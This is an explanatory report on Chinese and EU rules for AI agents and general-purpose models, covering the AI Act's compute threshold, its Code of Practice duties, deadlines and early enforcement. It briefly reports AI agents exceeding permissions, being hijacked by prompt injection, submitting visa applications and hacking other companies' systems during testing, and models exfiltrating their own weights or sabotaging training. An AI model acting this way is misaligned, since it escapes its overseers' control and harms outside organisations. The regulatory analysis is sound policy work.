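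Zhao finds in *China's new AI rules* that the earlier rules, including those on generative AI, gave only limited guidance on autonomous agents. Security researchers have found agents leaking company data and stealing credentials. They have also shown that attackers can make an agent take unauthorised actions by hiding instructions in material it reads, a technique called prompt injection. A rule on the content of a chatbot's answers does little against prompt injection, because the harm comes from the agent's actions and the agent may never show the user any forbidden text.

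Companies can use the guidance to prepare for the standard, and some customers may require them to. China Briefing expects that state-owned enterprises could ask bidders to conform to the grading standard before any law requires it. A supplier to a state bank could therefore be contractually bound to comply while a rival that sells only to consumers is not.

### How far the standard covers frontier risk

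The project overlaps with frontier risk mainly on loss of control. An agent that exceeds its permissions or pursues something its user didn't intend is a small version of the problem researchers worry about in much more capable systems. Limits on access, a working stop button and reliable logs help in both cases. For example, even a very capable agent can't misuse a payment system it can't reach. A standard that made such controls routine across hundreds of products could also lead to better tools and more inspectors who know how to use them.

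But the planned scope leaves out several places where severe harm could start, most importantly inside AI companies. Developers use and test their strongest models before the public has access, sometimes with fewer safeguards. The Anthropic model that submitted visa applications did so during testing. A Chinese standard for products and services offered to the public might not cover a similar incident at a Chinese developer, even if the agent affected people outside the company.

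As officials have described it, the standard also does not cover model development. A standard for agent applications can limit what a finished product does, but it would not by itself require a developer to test a new model for dangerous knowledge, protect its weights from theft or stop training it. Those precautions apply to the model, and one model can support thousands of agents. If the weights are public, someone can also build a new agent from them without the required controls. Doing so might break Chinese law, but that would be unlikely to deter a criminal abroad.

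Deliberate misuse also fits the four named risks poorly. An agent that helps a user attack a power grid may be staying within its permissions, using its tools as designed and following the user's intent. The Opinions call for measures against automated attacks, fraud and other crimes, so the drafters could include misuse. If they don't, the standard would mainly protect users from their own agents, with less protection for other people whom users might harm.

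China's Framework 2.0 covers loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, and Framework 3.0 recommends stronger management of open-source safety. But both are voluntary, so the documents that deal most directly with frontier risk have less legal force than the planned standard for everyday agents. This may be partly because a mandatory standard can contain only what inspectors can verify.

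It may also reflect a difference of opinion. According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts think that American stories about runaway agents assume "unlimited resources and unlimited permissions". They argue that people can cap an agent's computing power and spending, restrict its access and shut it down. They have a point, since operators usually control most of the ways an agent can act. But this protection depends on operators setting those limits and on the limits holding. An OpenAI system hacked another company's platform in 2026, and the Chinese project lists loss of control over permissions as a risk. Limits also become harder to maintain as agents get better at finding software flaws and as companies give them more authority to save time.

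The Opinions give little reason to expect China to add rules soon on agents used inside AI laboratories. They encourage companies to develop agents for scientific research and for every stage of software engineering, from analysing requirements to writing and testing code. An AI developer could use the same agents to help build its next model, but the Opinions set no separate safeguards for that use.

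## The EU's systemic-risk tier: which models it covers and what it requires

The EU puts its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on the companies that supply the underlying models, whereas China's planned standard would apply to finished agent products. Most providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must do all of this and also control systemic risk, even if they release their models as open source.

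### How a model enters the tier

Under *Article 51* in the European Commission's text of the AI Act, a model belongs in the tier if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Because that is hard to judge before a model is trained and tested, the Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication).

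Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission after the model passes the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Because companies reserve computing power well before they train a large model, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) ask providers to estimate total training compute before the main training run starts, and to notify then if the estimate exceeds the threshold. The notification states the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30%.

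The European Commission has to publish a list of the models in the tier, but no official count seems to be available as of early December 2026. In December 2024 it wrote that "a handful of companies" developed such models, and its publication *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* still refers to a "small number" of providers. Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code, and 22 companies had signed its safety chapter by September 2026, so the tier should contain at most 43 providers (22 is just over half of 43). The number is probably far lower, because many of the signatories look too small to train a model large enough for the tier.

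### Estimating training compute

For a standard language model, the guidelines give a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (the fragments of text the model learns from). The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training process works out how to correct it.

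| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| **Parameters** | 405 billion | 70 billion |
| **Training tokens** | 15.6 trillion | 15 trillion |
| **Calculation** | 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) | 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) |
| **Training compute** | About 3.8 × 10²⁵ | About 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| **Above 10²⁵?** | Yes | No |

These figures match two of the Llama 3.1 models that Meta released in 2024. The smaller model would have crossed the threshold if it had been trained on about 24 trillion tokens. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens crosses it at about 111 billion parameters.

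Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for them P should be the number used per token. Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens, and the model uses 40 billion of its 600 billion parameters for each token. Its training compute is about 3.6 × 10²⁴, well below the threshold. If the developer used all 600 billion in the calculation, it would get 5.4 × 10²⁵ and notify the Commission unnecessarily.

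A provider can also estimate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the training time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed it achieves. Running at half their peak speed, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 23 days.

Providers must generally count all compute that adds to the model's capabilities, including later fine-tuning (further training on new data). They must also count the compute used to generate private training data, including examples they discard. They can leave out safety tests and failed experiments.

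### What training compute misses

The Commission admits that training compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It uses the measure anyway because providers can estimate it fairly easily, even before the model exists.

Training compute excludes the compute used at inference, when the finished model answers questions. A company can let its model reason for longer, or have it try several answers and pick the best. This may let the model solve much harder problems without changing its training compute.

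Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, causes a similar problem. The guidelines let the developer leave out the compute used to train the large model, so the small one may inherit many dangerous capabilities and still fall below the threshold. More efficient training has the same effect, and the law firm Pinsent Masons asked what the Chinese developer DeepSeek's efficiency means for the threshold.

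In principle, a model as capable as the most advanced ones belongs in the tier even if it took little compute to train. But unless the Commission adds other benchmarks, only training compute triggers the duty to notify, so the Commission would have to find out about such a model in some other way.

### Contesting the classification, and designation

A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model does not belong in the tier. It must send its arguments with the notification, along with evidence such as actual or forecast benchmark results. The burden of proof is on the provider, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission agrees, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

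A provider can't keep a model out of the tier by pointing to its safeguards. The Commission thinks a dangerous model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks, which someone has to keep managing. The better argument is that the model is no longer among the most advanced. A new model with the abilities of the 405-billion-parameter one would have been close to the frontier in 2024 but would be far behind it in late 2026, so its provider would have a reasonable case for keeping it out of the tier.

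The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the list of factors in Annex XIII of the Act, including the model's parameters, data, compute, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. The Commission could therefore designate a small model that a great many businesses rely on. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

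### Companies that modify someone else's model

A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For the 405-billion-parameter model, that means training it on another 5.2 trillion tokens. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold for a model in the systemic-risk tier is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

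A company whose changes to a model in the tier meet this test must notify the Commission and take on the same duties as the original provider. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently large enough. The test spares thousands of businesses that adapt models for ordinary purposes, but someone can weaken a model's safeguards with far less training than it requires. Fine-tuning the larger model on a billion tokens would take less than a 15,000th of its original training compute. The one-third test is only an indicator, so the Commission could still argue that such a change significantly increased the risk.

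### The four duties of Article 55

Article 55 lists four duties in a few lines, and the 40-page *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) explains how a provider can meet them. A provider that signs the chapter has to produce two main documents. The Framework describes how the company manages systemic risk in general, and a Model Report explains why the risks of a particular model are acceptable.

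| Step | Deadline | What the AI Office receives |
|---|---|---|
| **Notification** (required by the Act itself) | Two weeks after the provider knows the model will pass the threshold | The compute estimate |
| **Framework** | Four weeks after notification, and at least two weeks before release | An unredacted copy within five business days of internal approval |
| **Model Report** | By release | The report. An interim version can replace it for up to 15 business days if the Office thinks the provider is acting in good faith. |
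| **Model Report update** | At least every six months for the provider's most capable models, with some exceptions | The new version within five business days of internal approval |
| **Framework assessment** | At least every 12 months | Any resulting update to the Framework |

#### Evaluation and adversarial testing

The Act requires providers to evaluate their models, including by red-teaming them. Signatories of the Code must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large groups or powerful people. They must also look for other risks, such as those to critical infrastructure.

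A test that doesn't bring out a model's full abilities can make a dangerous model look safe. Testers therefore have to get at least as much out of the model as a capable criminal could, for example by giving it better tools or more computing power at inference. Samwald and colleagues consider 20 business days long enough for most tests. The Model Report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so officials can see what the model did as well as how it scored.

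Independent outsiders must also test the model. A provider can skip this if the model is no riskier than one that has already passed, or if the provider searched early for a qualified evaluator but failed to appoint one. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is understandable while there are few qualified evaluators, but a reluctant provider could use it to avoid outside testing.

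#### Assessment and mitigation

The provider works out how each risk could lead to harm, estimates the probability and severity, and compares the result with limits it has set. For the four main risks, it must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. For example, the levels for cyberattacks might run from finding known flaws to breaking into a well-defended network without human help. The provider adds a safety margin in case its tests missed something or its safeguards fail.

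If the risk is not acceptable, the provider must not proceed. It must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 made a similar promise. Signatories of the Code still choose their own thresholds, but they now have to justify them to a regulator that can test the model and fine the company for breaching the Act.

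The assessment continues after release. The provider may have to revisit its reasoning after a large increase in inference compute, access to new tools or a serious incident. The Code therefore covers part of what the threshold misses, but only for models already in the tier.

Signatories must also decide who inside the company is responsible. One way is to have a board committee oversee the process and a senior executive monitor it, provided that the executive does not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a checklist and treats this division of responsibilities as the part of the commitment that most needs clarifying. It came out in October 2026, fifteen months after the Code, so signatories had to interpret that part themselves until then.

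#### Serious-incident reports

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code turns this into deadlines that depend on the harm:

- **Two days** for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- **Five days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of secure storage
- **Ten days** for a death
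- **Fifteen days** for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights

A provider must report an incident if it reasonably suspects that its model was involved. It then updates the report at least every four weeks and sends a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. The deadlines for first reports run from the day the provider learns of its model's involvement, so a company that monitors its models badly may report an incident late without missing a deadline. Samwald and colleagues partly address this by requiring signatories to look for incidents in police reports, news coverage and social media.

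#### Cybersecurity

A provider must protect both the model and the computers that hold it. Under the Code, it must at least plan its defences against about ten experienced hackers who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack, and against insiders, including AI models that try to escape or sabotage training. The Code lists measures such as a register of every copy of the weights, strong encryption and background checks on staff with access. A provider may use other measures that achieve the same purpose.

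The Code's security minimum is much more precise than the 2023 White House commitment on model weights, but it explicitly describes only attackers who do not work for a state. A provider must also consider "other expected threat actors", which for a leading company should include foreign intelligence services, but the Code does not specify in similar detail how strong the defences against them must be. It also exempts a model from these security requirements if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little.

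### What signing the Code changes

For signatories, the European Commission mainly checks whether they are following the Code. It may also reduce a company's fine if the company carried out its commitments. The Commission promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented all their commitments as acting in good faith.

If a provider uses its own method instead of following the Code, the Commission suggests comparing that method with the Code measure by measure, so even a company that rejects the Code may have to study it closely. Such a company can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models. These demands are reasonable if the company has a better method, but they leave little reason to refuse the Code just to save work.

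Because signing brings no presumption of conformity, a court could still decide that the Act demands more than the Code does.

### Who has signed

About 26 companies were among the first to sign, according to Kroet (2025). By 9 September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 names, with no explanation for the lower number. It includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It also includes smaller European companies such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias, which can sign the safety chapter even if none of their models is in the tier.

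xAI signed only the safety chapter. In July 2025 it said that it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the Act and the Code harmful to innovation, and the copyright rules an overreach. It therefore has to show in another way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

Meta announced that it would not sign any of the Code, PPC Land reported that month. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Yet Meta later signed the White House accord, so it seems to object more to the Code's content and legal weight than to written commitments in general.

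No major Chinese developer is on the list. The Act applies to foreign companies that offer their models in the EU, so any Chinese provider in the tier has to meet Article 55 by its own method.

Even signatories may not cooperate fully. In March 2026, before the Commission could enforce the rules, an AI Office official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones hesitated to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

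### Is the tier too weak?

The most serious complaint is that the duties apply only once a model reaches the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. Zhang Ying (2026), in Internet Law Review, argues that this could exempt a dangerous model inside a laboratory, such as the OpenAI system that hacked Hugging Face during testing.

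The Commission has narrowed this gap but probably not closed it. Its guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with the main training run, so a provider that plans to release a model must manage its risks from then on. They also count internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A company that used a model only to help design its successor could still argue that neither condition applied. The guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word.

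Critics also complain that companies choose their own limits on risk. This is a weakness, but a fixed limit would need better tests than anyone has. As a partial substitute, the Code requires "state of the art" methods, so a company can't keep using an outdated test. Outsiders will find it harder to judge the results, because signatories publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can remove sensitive commercial information.

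### Is it too heavy?

Google signed the Code but warned that the Act and the Code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, companies also find it hard to interpret the distinctions on capability, modification and systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge notes that the Commission keeps wide discretion over which models count as "the most advanced". A company planning a model two years ahead cannot know where that line will be. The compute threshold gives it some certainty, which is a good reason to keep a number in the rules, even a crude one.

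The objection that the Code demands too much work is weaker for the largest companies. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a late draft with what leading developers already did and found precedents for many of its safety measures. Much of the extra work for those companies is documenting their practices and meeting deadlines. A newcomer has more to build, although the Code lets small and medium-sized companies write less detailed reports. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) also provides a free template based mainly on the Code.

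Critics on both sides dislike the 10²⁵ threshold. Sacks objected that the same figure in Anthropic's draft bill would eventually cover far too many companies, and his objection applies here too. The threshold also misses efficient models that may be more dangerous. The Commission could answer both complaints by raising the threshold, which Article 51 already requires it to update as technology changes, and by designating more models individually. But designation takes skilled staff to find the right models and defend each decision. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

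## The EU's staggered dates, from proposal to enforcement powers

The European Commission's draft of the AI Act, proposed on 21 April 2021, had no systemic-risk tier. It sorted AI systems by their intended use, such as screening job applicants, so it barely covered general-purpose models, which have no single intended use.

ChatGPT came out 19 months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on all "foundation models", its term for large models that others build on. The idea of a stricter tier for the most capable ones came only in the last months of negotiation. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. Negotiators kept the tier in the Act they agreed on 9 December 2023. Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, contrasts the EU's choice of binding rules with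 the ethics guidelines and recommendations that most regulators had issued. The EU nearly chose a non-binding approach for frontier models too.

| Date | What happened | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposed the Act, without the tier. | |
| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators agreed on the Act, with the tier. | 962 |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act entered into force. | 236 |
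| 2 August 2025 | The duties began to apply to new models. | 366 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gained its enforcement powers. | 365 |
| 2 August 2027 | The duties will reach models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. | 365 |

The duties began to apply more than four years after the proposal, but no company could have prepared for the tier in 2021, so it is fairer to count from the December 2023 agreement. Providers of new models then had about 20 months until the duties applied and 32 months until anyone could enforce them. Providers of older models have almost 44 months to comply.

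### The legislators' reasons

Legislators explained most of the Act's dates in its preamble. According to the European Commission's text of *Recital 179*, the Act as a whole was to apply from August 2026. The duties on general-purpose models came a year earlier because the technology and its adoption were moving fast. The bans on certain uses of AI, such as manipulative systems, came in February 2025 because legislators considered the risks unacceptable.

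The recital gives no reason for withholding the Commission's powers over model providers until August 2026. It states that the provisions on penalties should apply from August 2025, but *Article 113* makes an exception for the article on fining these providers. The Commission's powers to investigate them are in a part of the Act that applies from the general date of August 2026. Technology's Legal Edge interprets the exception as aligning the fines with the investigative powers, which doesn't explain why both start a year after the providers' duties.

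The most likely explanation is that the AI Office needed time to hire staff and learn how to evaluate models. Legislators had already accepted a similar gap for the banned uses, which were illegal for six months before any authority could fine anyone. They expected the early bans to affect "other procedures, such as in civil law", so they saw some value in a duty even before a regulator could enforce it.

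### What the AI Office did without powers

From August 2025 to August 2026, the AI Office could ask providers for information but could not compel them to give it. It also could not demand access to a model for testing, require safeguards or order the model's withdrawal. These powers matter more than fines in an emergency. When Anthropic announced Mythos and its unprecedented cyber capabilities in April 2026, the Office had to rely on the company's cooperation.

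Providers still had legal duties during the year, which the law firm HSF Kramer accurately called an "enforcement grace period". According to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act*, the Office expected providers to collaborate informally, while those with the most advanced models were legally obliged to notify it.

The Commission published two versions of its promise of first-year leniency to signatories of the Code. In its Q&A on the Code, it undertook not to accuse signatories of violating the Act if they were slow to implement their commitments. In its general FAQ, it wrote more guardedly that the Office would "not necessarily" consider such signatories to have broken their commitments, and gave cybersecurity as an example of a measure that might take time. Meta, which had refused to sign, received no such promise, although the Commission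 could not have fined it that year either.

By the summer of 2026, the Office had received information from providers and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff and a company discuss how the company could improve its risk assessment and safeguards. The European Commission described these dialogues as its "first tool of choice" and planned to continue them after August. It has not published what companies disclosed or changed as a result, so outsiders can't tell whether the dialogues made any model safer.

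Providers of every general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data, which is one duty that outsiders can check. Bertuzzi (2026) reported that in March 2026 the larger providers were reluctant to share information, including this summary. On 7 August 2026, five days after the Commission's powers began, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that many more providers had submitted summaries. The researchers had found 39 and thought that 20 models still lacked one. So a year after the duty began, perhaps a third of the expected summaries were missing.

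The late additions suggest that some providers had treated the enforcement date as the real deadline. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* later counted 80 summaries, though the increase may include summaries the lab had missed and summaries of newer models. It also found many of them vague or incomplete. This is only indirect evidence about systemic risk. A training summary mainly helps copyright holders and can embarrass a company, so providers have reasons to delay it that don't apply to a confidential safety report.

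### Whether anyone else could enforce the duties

Private parties may have been able to act while the Commission could not. Wolters Kluwer's *The AI Act provisions relating to copyright* argues that German courts could enforce two of the duties on all general-purpose models, the copyright policy and the training summary. The argument uses two German laws:

- **The Civil Code** lets someone claim damages for a breach of a law meant to protect them. An author could sue over the use of their own work, but would lose the right to do so once the provider had removed the work from the training data or made the required disclosure.
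- **The Act Against Unfair Competition** lets competitors seek an injunction against a company that breaks a rule on market conduct. A rival AI developer could sue, and perhaps an author too, as a seller of licences.

The second route looks more useful because the claimant does not have to show that the provider infringed any particular work. It also has a precedent in an October 2024 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, which allowed competitors to sue under the same German law over breaches of data protection rules, even though those rules have their own regulators and fines.

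The most obvious objection is that the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the rules on general-purpose models. A court could conclude that legislators meant to stop anyone else from enforcing them. But that provision did not apply until August 2026 either, and giving one public authority exclusive power does not necessarily bar private claims.

Enforcing the systemic-risk duties through these laws would be much harder. The duties in Article 55 mainly protect the public, whereas legislators described the copyright policy as necessary for a "level playing field" among providers, which helps to show that it protects competitors. A claimant would also need evidence, and a rival can't check whether a company properly tested its model for help with biological weapons as easily as it can notice a missing training summary.

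National regulators could not act instead, because the Act had not given them the job. Companies that build products on someone else's model also had no right to complain to the AI Office until August 2026. The Office now has a dedicated channel for these complaints and a tool for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

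### Whether the Commission can punish earlier conduct

The Act does not specify whether the Commission can fine a provider for something it did before 2 August 2026. The procedural rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) don't exclude fines for such conduct, but they don't settle the question either. They allow a fine within five years of the conduct or, if the conduct continues, within five years of the day it stops. Each formal step by the Commission, such as a request for information, restarts the five-year period, normally up to a limit of ten years.

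The case is easier when a breach continued after the Commission's enforcement powers began. Suppose a provider released a model in October 2025 without assessing its systemic risks and did not finish the assessment until 1 February 2027. The provider was still breaking the law after the powers began, so the Commission could fine it until at least February 2032.

If the same provider had completed the assessment in June 2026, the breach would have ended before any fine was possible. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits criminal penalties heavier than those that applied at the time of the offence, and EU courts have applied the principle against retroactive penalties to competition fines. The provider could therefore argue that the applicable fine in June 2026 was zero. The Commission could reply that the duty was already binding and that the Act had given providers notice of fines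 since 2024. The provider seems to have the stronger argument, because legislators deliberately delayed the article on fines.

The uncertainty also affects the size of a fine. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 101* lists the duration of the infringement among the factors the Commission must consider. In the first example, the breach lasted 16 months if counted from October 2025, but six if counted from August 2026. A signatory of the Code could also argue that it relied on the Commission's promise not to reproach it, since EU law protects expectations based on precise official assurances. The words "not necessarily" in the general FAQ would make that defence harder.

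### The extra two years for older models

Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Recital 179 does not explain why. Elsewhere in the preamble, legislators cited legal certainty, time to adapt and the need to avoid disrupting the market when discussing older high-risk systems. They probably had the same concerns about models.

Very similar models can have different deadlines if they are released on either side of the cut-off. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, so the duties applied to it from the start. If it had been released six days earlier, OpenAI would have had two more years to comply. The law firm WSGR advises providers to work out which deadline applies to each model and to document their reasons. This can be difficult because the Commission's guidelines generally treat a model that its provider develops further as the same model,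 so an updated version of an older model may keep the later deadline.

According to Mayer Brown (2025), the Commission's guidelines will not require providers, even in 2027, to retrain old models or make them "unlearn" data if that is impossible, if information about the training data is unavailable, or if retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. Providers must disclose and justify such gaps in their copyright policy and training summary.

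Many of these models will be out of commercial use by then, which limits the harm the extension could do. Models with public weights are different because people can keep using copies indefinitely. For example, Meta will have to meet the systemic-risk duties for its largest Llama 3.1 model by August 2027 or successfully contest its classification as a systemic-risk model.

### The late Code and other guidance

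The Code of Practice was due by 2 May 2025, three months before the duties applied. The independent experts delivered it to the Commission on 10 July, 69 days late, so providers had 23 days to study it instead of 92.

The drafting process was unusually open. The Commission launched it in July 2024 with more than 1,400 participants, and the 13 experts in charge worked through three rounds of consultation, 40 workshops and over 1,600 written submissions. This was hard to finish in nine months, and disagreement between companies and campaigners made it harder.

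Other documents came even closer to the deadline or after it:

| Document | Published | When providers or the Commission needed it |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on who has to comply | 18 July 2025 | 15 days later |
| Template for training summaries | 24 July 2025 | 9 days later |
| Template for reporting serious incidents | November 2025 | About three months earlier |
| Procedure for evaluating models and imposing fines | 21 July 2026, in force on 10 August | 8 days before it entered into force |

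The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the guidelines' date, and the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* gives the date of entry into force in the last row. The Commission was still recruiting its scientific panel in September 2025, and the panel first met only shortly before August 2026.

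According to Mätzler and Jokic's *General-purpose AI models*, the delays led to speculation that the duties would also be postponed. In the summer of 2025, dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause. The Commission kept the date but promised signatories leniency for the first year. This was a reasonable compromise for the largest developers, which already followed much of the Code. A smaller provider without lawyers in Brussels was much less likely to be ready in three weeks.

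### Why the standards for high-risk systems are late

The Act's rules for high-risk AI systems had a similar problem on a larger scale. They cover uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. Companies that followed harmonised standards were supposed to receive a presumption of conformity. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver these standards by the end of April 2025, which would have left companies 15 months to implement them. The standards were still unfinished when the rules were due to apply.

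The Commission made its request to the standards bodies more than a year before the Act was final, so they started from a text that was still changing. They also had to write technical requirements for areas such as bias and human oversight, where engineers have less experience than they do with electrical safety. A European standard needs broad agreement among national delegations, whose experts usually have other jobs. The Commission's review then takes more time.

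The Commission could have filled the gap with "common specifications", technical requirements it adopts itself, but these were late too. Its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were due in February 2026 and were still only a draft that August. A company could therefore be unsure both whether the rules applied to it and how to meet them.

Many national governments had also failed to set up their authorities on time. Some high-risk products need a certificate from an independent assessment body, and their manufacturers cannot comply until governments have approved bodies to issue it.

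### The AI Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules as part of a package usually called the AI Omnibus. According to Lawfare, the delay it proposed depended on whether standards and assessment bodies were ready. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, replaced this with fixed dates. The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment moved by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products moved by a year, to 2 August 2028.

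Fixed dates are the better choice. Companies help write the standards, so a rule that took effect only when the standards were ready would have given some companies a reason to work slowly. Companies can also plan around a date more easily than around a future Commission decision.

The Parliament adopted its position on the Omnibus on 16 June 2026, and the Council agreed on 29 June. The new law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have applied. Because a proposal to postpone a law does not suspend it, a careful company had to prepare for the old date until almost the last week.

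Legislators did not change the dates for general-purpose models. The law firm Steptoe says the Omnibus does not suspend or defer these duties, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers on schedule. The amending regulation contains no explanation for treating these duties differently from the high-risk rules, but several are plausible. The duties had already applied for almost a year, the Code was available, and one regulator supervised a small number of mostly wealthy companies. The high-risk rules would have applied to many more businesses and required authorities in all 27 member states.

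The Omnibus closed one route by which the Code could have become binding. The original Act let the Commission approve a code and give it general validity across the EU. The EU removed that power on the grounds that codes have limited legal effect and do not need such approval. The Commission can still write common rules itself if it finds the Code inadequate.

The same law also set some much shorter deadlines. From 2 December 2026, 128 days after the law entered into force, it banned AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Providers of image and text generators already on the market in August had until the same day to add machine-readable marks to their output. Legislators evidently think companies can meet a narrow duty in four months when the method is known.

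### The arguments over postponement

Supporters of the delay argue that companies had no standards to comply with. The standards are optional, so in principle a company could have interpreted the Act on its own, but it might then have had to redo the work if the official standard differed. Large companies can afford to redo work more easily than small ones. Legislators concluded that keeping the old date risked raising costs significantly.

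The shortage of assessment bodies is a stronger argument for delay, but it applies to only part of the rules. Most providers of recruitment or credit-scoring software are allowed to assess their own systems, so they do not need an outside certificate. Legislators could have kept the original date for the clearest duties on these systems, such as keeping logs, and postponed the rest.

The systemic-risk tier also shows that a lack of harmonised standards does not by itself require a delay. Providers in that tier have no such standards either, so they used a code written in about a year. The code was late, and the Commission responded by being lenient at first. A similar interim code for high-risk systems would have had to cover far more products, but the Commission had more than two years after the political agreement to attempt one.

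Opponents of postponement point out that it penalises companies that prepared. A recruitment-software firm that hired compliance staff for August 2026 paid for 16 months of work that its rivals could put off. Some of that work remains useful because the duties will still take effect, but the firm may have turned down customers or delayed products to meet the original deadline.

Postponement also makes later dates less credible. In July 2025 a Commission spokesperson ruled out any pause, and four and a half months later the Commission proposed one for high-risk systems. Suppose preparing on time costs a company €2 million and being caught unprepared would cost it €3 million. It should prepare if it thinks the date is more than two-thirds likely to hold. If it thinks the date is only 50% likely to hold, its expected loss from waiting is €1.5 million, so it waits. If enough companies reason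 this way, they can cause another postponement, because legislators will again find that industry isn't ready.

The delay also permanently exempts more systems. Under the amended Act, a high-risk system on the market before the new application date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Once one unit has been lawfully sold, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. A private employer could therefore buy recruitment software that first went on sale in November 2027 and use it for years without the rules applying, as long as the design stayed the same. Providers of older general-purpose models get no such permanent exemption and must comply by August 2027, whether or not they change the models.

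## The first months of EU enforcement

The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and entered other organisations' systems, and these incidents became the first test of the new powers. By 6 December the Commission had asked both companies for information, but had not announced a formal investigation, restricted a model or fined anyone.

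### From dialogue to withdrawal

The Commission would usually start with the mildest of its powers, although only some of them depend on an earlier step.

| Power | What has to come first | Known use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Informal dialogue** | Nothing | With providers since 2025 |
| **Request for information** (Article 91) | A need for the information to check compliance | Since 24 August |
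| **Evaluation of a model** (Article 92) | Too little information from requests, or a systemic risk to investigate | None announced |
| **Risk-reduction measures** (Article 93) | An evaluation that raised serious concern | None announced |
| **Restriction, withdrawal or recall** (Article 93) | A judgment that the step is necessary and appropriate | None announced |
| **Fine** (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach, and a chance for the provider to respond | None |

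In an informal dialogue with the AI Office, the company decides how much to disclose. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that these talks may intensify now that the Office has formal powers. A company has more reason to answer informal questions if the Office can later require it to answer.

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand the documents a provider must keep and any other information needed to check compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, set a deadline, and list the fines for a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer. The provider remains responsible for the answer even if its lawyers write it.

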